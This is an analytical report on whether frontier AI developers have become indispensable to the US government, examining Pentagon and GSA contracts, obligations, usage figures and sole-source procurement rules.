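# Signs that AI firms are becoming indispensable to the state

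## What does it mean for an AI firm to be indispensable to the state?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Governments, especially the US government, buy these companies' models for their armed forces and civil agencies. They also subsidise the datacentres that run AI and take shares in technology firms. Since November 2025, when an OpenAI executive spoke of a federal "backstop" (a government promise to cover losses), Americans have argued openly about whether the state would rescue a developer that ran out of money.

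Many observers read these dealings as signs that the state can no longer do without certain developers. This is a strong claim, because a firm is indispensable to a state only if the state could not replace what the firm supplies at an acceptable cost and in an acceptable time. A government can spend heavily on a company, or even own part of it, and still be able to replace what it supplies.

### The developers and the companies behind them

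OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, delayed its plans to list on the stock market. It then raised money from investors in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Nairametrics (2026) reported. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed that month. It raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, including stock options, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading. In October, its sales were running at $81 billion a year.

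Google and Meta also train frontier models, but they can pay for them out of older businesses. Each has annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars (Trout, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). OpenAI and Anthropic have no older businesses to draw on, and they rent much of their computing power from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud datacentres. Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next seven to ten years. *Anthropic's IPO* puts the company's commitments to all partners at more than $600 billion, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports a higher estimate, from the firm Inviu, of about $865 billion.

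AI firms also receive money from their suppliers. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders. OpenAI's funding round of February 2026 included $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's investor, lender, cloud provider, marketplace operator, customer and competitor. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

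An agency that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud relies on two companies, and either could interrupt the service, which matters for any claim that one of them is indispensable. If the developer went bankrupt, someone else could still use the datacentres and chips. But the developer might have a working model and nowhere to run it if the cloud provider stopped.

### What would the state lose, and for how long?

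The most direct test of whether an AI firm is indispensable to the state is to ask what the state would lose, and for how long, if the firm stopped supplying it tomorrow.

Whether an AI firm is indispensable to the state depends on how hard it would be to replace, which spending alone does not show. Suppose two agencies each pay a developer $50 million a year. One uses the model to draft letters and could move to a rival's within a week. The other would have a serious problem if it lost its developer, because it has built the model into a classified network on which no rival model yet has permission to run, and a replacement would take a year.

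Social scientists worked out the reasoning behind this test long before AI. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other provides, and falls as it becomes easier to get the same thing elsewhere. He also counted what a party must give up to use those alternatives. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, found much the same idea in centuries of ordinary usage, in which depending on someone means being worse off if the relationship ends. He also cited the economist Albert Hirschman, who equated a country's gain from trade with how much poorer it would be if the trade stopped. By that reasoning, an agency's dependence on a supplier should be measured by the supplier's advantage over the next best option, rather than by its full usefulness.

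The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye (2012), in *Power and interdependence*, call the costs that arrive before anyone has changed policy "sensitivity", and the costs that remain after a government has adjusted "vulnerability". Two countries may each import 35% of their oil and suffer equally when the price jumps. If one can turn to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is far more vulnerable. The United States once imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye point out that this figure is little evidence of vulnerability without an estimate of what substitutes would require "in time as well as money".

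The harm from a shock can be drawn as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the total. For a lost AI supplier, the curve would start at the level of the first day's disruption and fall as agencies moved their work elsewhere. The curve's width is the switching time, the period between deciding to drop a supplier and no longer using it. A firm may therefore be dispensable even if its sudden absence would cause two weeks of chaos, and a less conspicuous supplier could matter more if it took two years to replace.

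Commercial customers seem able to switch AI providers even when one firm appears dominant. In one week of October 2026, Anthropic received 60.5% of the AI spending that the payments company Ramp could see among its business customers. But many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract, as Grandhi notes, and can cut their use as rival models improve. This is only a rough guide to governments, because classified networks and security approvals can make switching much slower for them than for a software company.

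The word "acceptable" in the definition leaves room for judgement. A tax office might accept a three-month gap in service that a military command could not tolerate in wartime. Keohane and Nye treat a government's willingness to endure the harm as part of its vulnerability, so the same firm, with the same contracts, could be indispensable to one government and only useful to another.

### Dependence, support and control

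A state can need a firm, help it or direct it, and each can happen without the others. In public debate, people tend to confuse the three, treating a subsidy as proof that the state needs a firm or assuming that the state controls any firm it needs.

Most countries outside the United States and China risk becoming dependent on AI firms that they neither finance nor direct. Those two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other state reaches the best models through foreign companies' cloud services and programming interfaces. A ministry that builds its work around such a service can come to need the company that develops it.

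A state can support a firm without depending on it, and a 1972 bank rescue shows this more clearly than any example from AI. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the US agency that insures bank deposits, lent up to $60 million to keep the Bank of the Commonwealth in Detroit open. The law allowed this only for a bank that was essential to its community. Congress seems to have meant the only bank in a small town, which is close to testing whether customers have an alternative, but officials read "community" much more broadly. The Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* (2017) finds it hard to believe that financial markets could not have coped with the failure. The officials' declaration that the bank was essential is weaker evidence of dependence than proof that nobody could have replaced it.

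A state can control an AI firm without supporting it, as the US government did with Anthropic in June 2026. It imposed an export control on Anthropic against the company's objections. In the same days, the US Department of Defense announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, as Fortune (2026) reported. The department may still have depended on Anthropic for the remaining workflows, but that dependence was shrinking.

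### Economic and strategic importance

*Historical Echoes* (Farber, 2012) traces the phrase "too big to fail" to a 1975 *Business Week* headline about Lockheed, an arms and aircraft manufacturer that the US government had rescued four years earlier. In July 1984 the press applied it to Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank that the government was bailing out. That autumn a senior regulator admitted to Congress that he had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks, and Representative Stewart McKinney replied: "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The phrase became common after that, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

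"Too big to fail" now describes a firm whose collapse would do so much damage that people expect a government to rescue it. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, defined such a firm by its size, complexity, interconnectedness and critical functions. Zhang's *Are AI Companies Too Big to Fail?* applies his definition to AI companies. A firm can meet this definition without selling anything to the government. A small company that is the only maker of a vital component may be indispensable even if it is too small to disrupt any market. Financial failure also need not interrupt supply, since an insolvent company can keep serving its customers under new owners.

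Governments have rescued companies for both economic and strategic reasons. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* contrasts the American carmakers, which Washington rescued in 2008 and 2009 largely to protect jobs, with Lockheed, which it rescued for its role in military production. AI developers are unlike the carmakers because they employ comparatively few people. Their economic importance comes from share prices and from the debts and contracts of the companies around them. According to the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025), seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, by mid-2025, in good part because of the AI boom.

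The strategic case rests on defence, intelligence and rivalry with China. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race has made AI firms look "too strategically important" to fail, and that public money now protects them in a way that resembles a bailout. This argument concerns how companies and politicians present the firms and does not establish how much any agency would lose without them.

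Commentators disagree about whether strategic importance would survive a financial collapse. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks it could. His *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning developers that fail in the market into national laboratories, which makes sense only if their work is worth more to the public than to investors. Leicht expects a crash to weaken the strategic argument too, because opponents of a rescue would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets. That is a plausible political forecast, but Leicht made it within weeks of the backstop remark, when he thought the strategic case rested on belief in future progress. By June 2026 the Pentagon had enough work running on these models to count it in workflows, and a fall in a developer's share price would not by itself make that work less useful.

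### One firm or the whole sector

Leicht also asks whether needing AI means needing OpenAI. It doesn't necessarily, as long as other developers sell models that can do the same work. The stoppage test therefore has two versions. In one, a single developer stops and its rivals continue. In the other, all developers stop together, perhaps because chip supplies fail or investors pull out of the whole industry. A state could find the second intolerable even if the first caused little more than inconvenience.

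When the Pentagon announced its move away from Anthropic's models, it said it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". Each additional supplier makes it easier for the government to do without any one of them. But if agencies also hand more work to AI, the industry as a whole becomes harder to do without. Trout argued in late 2025 that American administrations of both parties increasingly saw the industry as critical to the economy and to national security. That is one of his two conditions for expecting a rescue after a disaster; the other is that the disaster is large enough to force an emergency response. His argument is about the industry as a whole and doesn't predict what would happen to any one company.

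The two versions of the test overlap because one developer's collapse could spread to others. Leicht finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed, given its many interlinked deals and its influence on investor confidence. But he also points out that other companies could take over its datacentres and chips and hire its staff, which would limit the lasting damage. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a government that buys from both as a precaution still has suppliers that share an investor.

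The opposite danger is that the market shrinks to a single supplier. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in May 2026 that the government could lose some of its power to protect national security if any one AI provider became too big to fail. CNAS (2026) already saw meaningful concentration among model developers and infrastructure owners.

### Four signs in the public record

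Governments rarely publish the information needed to apply the stoppage test, such as how long each agency would take to change suppliers, but public records offer four indirect signs of indispensability.

| Sign | What it could show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract values | Agencies rely on the firm's models for a growing share of their work. | The figure may be a ceiling, the most an agency can spend, or the money may pay for trials. |
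| Buying without competition | Officials know of no other firm that could do the job in time. | Officials may be in a hurry, or may be using rules that exempt prototypes from competition. |
| Datacentre subsidies | The government wants the developers' computing capacity to grow on its own soil. | Regions compete for investment of any kind, and the benefit may go to the datacentre's owner. |
| State shareholdings | The government regards the firm as too important to leave to private investors. | The government may want a financial return, or a say in the firm's decisions. |

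Contracts are the closest of these to dependence, but they can also be a way for the government to support a company. Trout notes that a government can prop up a critical industry through favourable loans or contracts as well as open bailouts, and the AI Now Institute sees government purchasing as a way to secure demand for AI companies. A $50 million contract is evidence of dependence if the agency could not do its work without the model, but the agency may instead have bought the model mainly to keep its maker in business.

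## How much do defence and intelligence agencies pay frontier AI developers?

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to the public records of those agreements, it has legally committed about $2 million to each company. Intelligence agencies publish no comparable figures. Defence and intelligence agencies also use AI models through other contractors, such as Palantir or Amazon, and the records then list the contractor instead of the developer. The known sums are therefore a minimum. They are also a poor guide to dependence, because the Pentagon came to rely heavily on Anthropic's model while committing very little to Anthropic directly.

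### From ceiling to payment

A contract's ceiling value is only an upper limit. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed to pay, and a payment is money that has reached the company. An agency can sign a contract with a high ceiling, obligate a small part for the first tasks and pay that part as the company delivers, without ever having to obligate the rest.

The potential value of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is far higher than the amount obligated. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), one of the Pentagon's regular notices of its larger contracts, puts the agreement's value at $200,000,000. The obligation at signing was $1,999,998, or 1% of that. Small first obligations are not unusual. On the same day, the Air Force announced an avionics contract with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and obligated $8.8 million, about 0.4%. But according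 to HigherGov, a commercial site that copies federal procurement records, the total obligation to OpenAI was still $2.0 million on 31 March 2026, although officials had by then extended the agreement to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar.

Other prototype projects get much closer to their ceilings. The news site Banner and Backbone found in federal records that by August 2026 the Navy had committed $201.9 million to a project by the military drone maker Shield AI, 87% of the $231.6 million ceiling. Because this share varies between projects, applying a standard discount to a headline value won't reliably estimate the money committed.

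The figures for the other three developers are older. HigherGov's records for Anthropic and Google date from August 2025, and xAI's figure comes from the original announcement.

| Developer | Ceiling | Obligation | Date of record | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $2.0 million | March 2026 | June 2027 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $2.0 million | August 2025 | July 2027 |
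| Google | $200 million | $2.0 million | August 2025 | July 2027 |
| xAI | $200 million | $2.0 million | July 2025 | July 2026 (first estimate) |

Anyone can look up such amounts, but it takes more than one database:

1. For the ceiling, search the Pentagon's contract notices by company and date. The notice also gives the first obligation and an agreement number, which for OpenAI is HQ0883-25-9-0012.
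2. For later obligations, search for that number on SAM.gov, the federal procurement site. Its predecessor, FPDS.gov, was open to anonymous visitors, but in late February 2026 it began redirecting them to SAM.gov, where a search requires an account. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, describes the change.
3. For payments, use USAspending.gov, which lists the money paid out under ordinary contracts. It omits "other transaction agreements", the contract form that the Pentagon used for all four developers, so it has no payment figures for them.

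It is safer to search for awards by agreement number than by company name, because a developer may be listed under another name. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. But the notice for the fourth award, which EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reproduces, names AIQ Phase LLC. This is almost certainly xAI, since the terms are identical and the agreement number is the next in the series. A year later, Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, named Starshield AI as the supplier of xAI's Grok model.

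A search by number can also miss awards that nobody publicised. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. That is 75% more than the $2 million obligated under OpenAI's $200 million agreement, yet Poulson found almost no public discussion of the Cyber Command award. Poulson calls it a payout, but the record shows only an obligation. The two awards bring OpenAI's recorded total to $5.5 million.

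### What the released contract papers show

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages about the four agreements. The news site The Intercept obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records. Officials had blacked out much of the text. The papers confirm the $200 million limit for each company and include later amendments, one of which covers OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

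The papers show more about what the Pentagon was buying than about what it paid. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreements also provide for a two-way exchange of information. The Intercept quotes a passage under which the developers were to forecast the risks of coming AI models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". If the Pentagon relies on these forecasts, it depends on the developers for advice as well as software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, said it was dubious that the companies were skilled at such forecasting. The Pentagon also signed with four companies, so it did not have to rely on only one for this advice.

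It is unclear which text of OpenAI's agreement is final. On 6 February 2026 the company and the government signed a document agreeing to expand the contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports on a version that The Intercept received, including its request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that this version was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. By the end of March, the public record of obligations showed no increase from the expansion. The money may have come later, or the Pentagon may have committed it under an unpublished agreement.

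### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their systems on its classified networks: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. Oracle, a software and cloud company, became the eighth, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. These agreements are larger steps towards dependence than the prototypes of 2025, because they put the models into daily military and intelligence work. They are also harder to price. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, asked the Pentagon for the financial terms and received no immediate answer.

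The list makes the purchase look bigger than it was. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its agreement was the one it had announced in early March. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified networks for years, and Reflection had not yet released a model. According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official told reporters that some of the companies had active contracts, while others had agreements and would sign formal contracts later. It is therefore safer to count one of these announcements as a sale only once there is a contract number and obligated funds.

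### What the records leave out

The US government publishes its total intelligence budget but not the individual contracts. Poulson reports that Anthropic has worked with the Central Intelligence Agency since at least late 2023, but no public database shows what the agency pays for that work. Classified military spending is equally hard to trace. An analyst who finds no intelligence contracts for a developer therefore cannot tell whether any exist.

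Sales through other contractors are a larger problem, because they can be missing from a developer's entries even when the contract is public. Claude reached classified users largely through Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses to analyse battlefields and identify targets. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Palantir had approval for classified work and that Anthropic agreed to integrate its models with Palantir's technology. The Pentagon also used Claude separately to analyse imagery and other intelligence. The government's Maven contract is with Palantir, and any money Palantir passes on to a developer is a private matter between the two companies.

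Agencies can also buy AI models through cloud providers. Months before OpenAI's first direct award, Microsoft gained approval to offer OpenAI's models at the highest classification level, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. An agency that uses them this way buys from Microsoft. Google sells both models and cloud services, and the Pentagon placed a $3.7 million order with it in September 2025 under a joint cloud contract, according to HigherGov. Determining how much of that, if any, was for AI models would require the order's detailed terms.

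Federal databases can list subcontracts, but the entries are unreliable. Poulson describes how a security researcher planted two false $1 subcontracts to OpenAI in the official data to expose a weakness, and they were still there in March 2026. The researcher said he could have entered any amount.

In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department did not know how many other transaction agreements it had or what they were worth. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the data were still poor. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports both findings and puts the Pentagon's spending through such agreements at $18 billion in 2024. Congress receives a yearly list of these agreements, but the public does not.

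New awards also take time to reach the databases. In November 2026, Banner and Backbone could not find a September radar award in the federal records, although trade journals had reported its value as $250 million. A search in December 2026 may likewise miss contracts that the Pentagon signed with AI developers that autumn.

### How large are these sums?

Even the full ceilings would be small compared with the developers' sales. If a developer received all $200 million over two years, the $100 million a year would be 0.2% of annual revenue of $50 billion. It would be about 0.12% of Anthropic's sales, which were running at $81 billion a year in October 2026.

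The sums are even smaller relative to the defence budget. Banner and Backbone puts the Pentagon's base budget request for fiscal 2027 at $1.1 trillion. The four ceilings total $400 million a year, or about 0.04% of that request. The recorded obligations of $8 million would cover about four minutes of spending under that budget.

A wider definition of an AI firm gives a much larger total. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted more than $5.8 billion that the Pentagon had earmarked for nine companies in one fiscal year, about 0.6% of a budget of nearly $1 trillion. Each company had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in one that had. The figure covers all their defence work, so it cannot be used to estimate spending on frontier models.

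Anthropic's prospectus for listing on the stock market states that government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to a Reuters report in Mint. That could still be a large sum, since 1% of $81 billion is $810 million, about 400 times Anthropic's recorded obligation under the 2025 agreement. The reported share may also exclude revenue from agencies that use Claude through Palantir or a cloud marketplace, since their contracts are with those companies.

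Losing a government contract would cost Anthropic little revenue, but SpaceX and Palantir depend on the government far more. SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned investors in its listing documents that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business. It also launches rockets and runs satellites for the government, so the warning is weak evidence of demand for Grok. Palantir's revenue from defence contracts grew by an average of 50% a year over a decade, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists credits a surge of military work with making the company profitable in 2022.

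These shares of revenue measure how much a company depends on the state. A government could provide little of a developer's revenue and still have no good replacement for that developer's model.

### How a small bill can hide heavy dependence

For more than a year, federal agencies could buy the leading models for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, or GSA (2025), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic followed within days with a $1 offer, and Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini. In September xAI, the last of the four to join, offered Grok through the GSA (2025) for $0.42 per agency.

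These prices make spending almost useless as a measure of reliance. The GSA claims that OpenAI's deal saved the government $1.4 billion in its first year, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal*. That figure presumably compares the price paid with normal prices, so it exaggerates the benefit if agencies would have bought much less at normal prices. Even so, agencies received a service with a very high list price, and the spending records would show little more than a few dollars.

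Agencies' near-free access ended in the autumn of 2026. Since 1 October they have paid OpenAI by usage, at half the standard price. Anthropic began charging by usage in late October, with a 40% discount. By then agencies were struggling with their dependence on promotional prices, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

The change should help show which agencies have come to need the models. An agency that tried a model because it was free may stop using it or move to a cheaper rival, whereas one that needs it will probably pay. Bills will also follow use more closely than before, although they will still be an uneven guide to it. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

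Low prices are only part of the explanation, since a model can also be a cheap component of a system that the military cannot easily do without. Maven is now a "program of record", with its own long-term funding in the defence budget. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Ranking the four developers by their obligations under the 2025 agreements would not have shown this reliance, because Anthropic would have come level with the other three.

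Michael may have overstated the reliance. He was defending the Pentagon's decision to remove Anthropic, and Microsoft already had permission to run OpenAI's models on classified networks. But even with permission to run a replacement model, engineers still have to connect it to the system, test it and retrain its users. The price of the old model doesn't reflect that work.

### Measuring use instead of money

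Counts of users, shares of workloads and records of missions supported show better than payments what an agency would lose without a developer's AI. The most complete public figures are for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service for sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors.

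Use of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, grew very quickly. Between its launch and mid-June 2026, it went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By early July it had almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September more than two million people, up to two-thirds of those it was built for, used it in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Constantin describes the 1.5 million as daily users, but the later figures make it more likely that it counted everyone who had used the service since its launch.

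Until the end of August, Google's Gemini was the only model from a frontier developer on GenAI.mil, so these numbers measured the reach of one company. ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August. Since then, a total for the whole service shows how much the Pentagon uses AI but not how much it uses any one developer's model. If people move easily among the three models, the total could grow even as the Pentagon depends less on Google. The Pentagon could clarify this by publishing the number of active users and requests for each model.

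In a count of users, someone who asks one question a week is also counted the same as an analyst who works with the model all day. One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Such an order raises the number of users whether or not they need the tool. Another official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or to an email inbox. Work of that kind would be slower without the service but would rarely stop.

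Figures for the civil agencies are less consistent. NDTV Profit, citing the GSA, reports that 3.5 million federal employees used ChatGPT under the $1 deal, while OpenAI says more than one million government employees have access to it. Use cannot exceed access, so the two figures probably measure different things. Anthropic reports that weekly users of its government service increased about eightfold between February and October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. Without the starting number, that could mean a few thousand people or several hundred thousand.

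The share of workloads is a better measure of reliance on a single developer. The Pentagon used this measure when it was replacing Claude, reporting that at least two-thirds of the work had moved by June 2026 and about 90% of the classified work by September. But these percentages give equal weight to a tool that drafts memos and one that helps select targets. A more useful version would list, for each system an agency cannot do without, the share of work that runs on each developer's model and whether a second model is already approved to take over.

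Effects on missions come closest to showing what agencies would lose without AI tools. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that soldiers of the Army's 101st Airborne Division worked with a Pentagon team on an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another tool, for a task force on World Cup security, cut a reporting job from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. If the first tool stopped working, the division would need 85 more hours each time it did the task. To measure its dependence on a developer, an analyst would also need to know how often it does the task, which model the agent uses and how long it would take to replace that model.

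## When does buying without competition show dependence?

When US officials give a contract to one firm without inviting rival offers, known as a sole-source award, they usually have to explain in writing why no other firm was suitable. The award is good evidence of dependence if officials searched the market and found no other firm that could do the job in time, but much weaker evidence if they were in a hurry, wanted secrecy or simply preferred the company. By this standard, the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier AI developers show little dependence on any one of them, because officials signed with four rivals within a month.

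### The rule and its exceptions

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 normally requires federal agencies to announce what they need and let any capable firm make an offer. Title 10, section 3204 of the U.S. Code (2022) lists seven exceptions for the Pentagon, most of which have little to do with whether the government could replace the supplier.

| Reason for skipping competition | Is it evidence that the supplier is indispensable? |
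|---|---|
| Only one firm, or a limited number, can meet the need, and no other type of product will do. | Yes, if officials searched the market properly. |
| The need is so urgent that delay would seriously injure the United States. | Weak. Rivals may exist but need more time. |
| The government wants to keep a supplier available for a national emergency, keep up essential research at a nonprofit institution, or hire an expert for a legal dispute. | Partly, in the case of suppliers. Officials fear losing the firm but may not rely on it now. |
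| A treaty requires it, or a foreign government that is paying for the purchase does. | No. |
| A statute names the supplier, or the agency wants a brand-name product for resale. | No. |
| Open bidding would reveal a need that has to stay secret. | No. Several firms may be able to meet it. |
| The head of the agency decides that it is in the public interest and tells Congress 30 days ahead. | It depends on the reasons. |

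The exception for "only one responsible source" is the closest to the definition of an indispensable firm. A "responsible" source is one that can carry out the contract. Officials must also find that no other type of product would meet the need. To buy ChatGPT under this exception, they would have to show that Claude, Gemini and Grok could not do the work, not just that only OpenAI makes ChatGPT.

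The Pentagon can also use this exception when a "limited number" of firms could meet the need. If it invited offers only from the frontier developers on that ground, it would be admitting that it depends on them as a group, but not on any one of them. The rule for civil agencies is narrower and mentions only one source, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 41, §3304*, an online summary of the statute.

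The exception for keeping a supplier available lets the Pentagon direct a contract to a company so that it will still be there in an emergency. If officials used it for an AI developer, they would be declaring that they feared losing the firm, but they might not depend on it at the time. They could even use the exception to keep a second-best developer in business so that the Pentagon did not have to rely on the best one.

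Officials may also treat the original supplier as the only source for follow-on work on a major system, or on highly specialised equipment or services. They can do this if switching suppliers would probably duplicate costs that competition would not recover, or delay the work unacceptably. These are nearly the same tests of cost and time that define an indispensable firm, so a justification on these grounds would be valuable evidence of dependence, especially if it included estimates in dollars and months. The agency may have created the dependence through its earlier purchases, even if the company won its first contract against several equally capable competitors.

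For most sole-source awards, the contracting officer must write a justification and have it approved. In the 2022 edition of the statute, the agency's senior procurement executive had to approve the justification for a contract above $75 million. The justification must describe the market survey or explain why there wasn't one, list the firms that expressed written interest, and state what the agency might do to remove barriers to competition next time. Officials cannot give their own poor planning as a reason. They must post the document online within 14 days of the award, or 30 days if the purchase was urgent, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §3204*.

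These documents are arguments by officials who want to make a purchase, much like the 1972 declaration that a Detroit bank was essential to its community. The list of interested firms is harder to slant. If three rivals wrote that they could do the work, officials who claim there was only one source need a good explanation of why those rivals were wrong.

### How a prototype can lead to a production contract

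There are no such justifications to read for the four developers' 2025 agreements, because the Pentagon signed them under different rules. It used other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. For prototypes, the rules are in title 10, section 4022, of the U.S. Code, and the process runs as follows:

1. **Officials decide that the project is a prototype.** The definition includes a pilot or new use of commercial technology for defence, so a trial of an existing AI model can qualify.
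2. **They check who is taking part and who is paying.** It is enough if a "nontraditional" defence contractor has a significant role. Other routes are open to small businesses, to projects with at least a third of their funding from outside the federal government, and to exceptional cases.
3. **They get approval.** Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that using this type of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and Congress must have 30 days' notice.
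4. **They choose the companies.** They must use competition "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves room for exceptions.
5. **They may move to production.** If they chose the companies competitively and the prototype succeeded, they can award a production contract to the same companies without a new competition. Above $100 million, a senior official must again find that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and must notify the congressional defence committees.

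The findings in steps 3 and 5 are about the form of contract. When officials call a prototype agreement "essential", they mean that type of contract, not the company that holds it.

A production contract awarded this way can look like a sole-source deal, but the company had to compete for the prototype. How strongly the contract suggests dependence is determined by how the other competitors performed. If the Pentagon tested four models, found all four adequate and took one into production, it would still have three possible replacements. If only one model worked, the contract would be much better evidence of dependence.

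A company can win a very large production award and still be dispensable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), describes a ten-year production agreement between the Army and Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets, worth up to $21.9 billion. The headsets had technical problems, and the Army reduced the programme and planned a new competition. It had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

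Programmes do not always use the follow-on authority either. GAO looked at 18 weapon systems that began with prototype agreements. Ten had moved, or planned to move, to ordinary contracts without using it, and only two planned to use it. Officials on those two said its main benefit was entering production without another competition. GAO did not choose the 18 systems to be representative, and they were mostly missiles, air defences and satellites. However, one of the two planning to use the authority was largely a software project, and its officials thought this made it a better fit. Programmes that buy AI models may therefore use the authority more often than weapons programmes do.

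### Has any AI developer's prototype reached production?

None of the four developers' 2025 agreements is known to have led to a production contract. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects*. But the federal record reproduced in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* still listed the agreement as a prototype when officials last changed it, on 31 March 2026.

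The models have gone well beyond trials. Biddle reports that the 2025 prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. When OpenAI and the Pentagon added limits on domestic surveillance in March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the change as an amendment to their existing contract. It is unclear whether the May 2026 agreements for classified networks are legally prototype agreements, production contracts or something else.

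A production award may therefore be a late sign of dependence, since the military can use a model for daily work while it is still officially a prototype. The public might also miss such an award. The Pentagon systematically tracks production awards made as other transaction agreements, but GAO found that it does not do the same for ordinary contracts that follow a prototype. For its report to Congress on fiscal 2023, the Pentagon collected the information by hand and listed 48 such contracts, but only seven were correctly listed. Most of the others were prototype or production agreements, and officials said that leaving a field out of their data request might have caused some of the errors.

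### Measuring purchases without competition

The simplest measure is the share of an agency's obligated spending with a firm that came through uncompeted awards. Follow-on production awards should be reported separately, since they come after an earlier competition.

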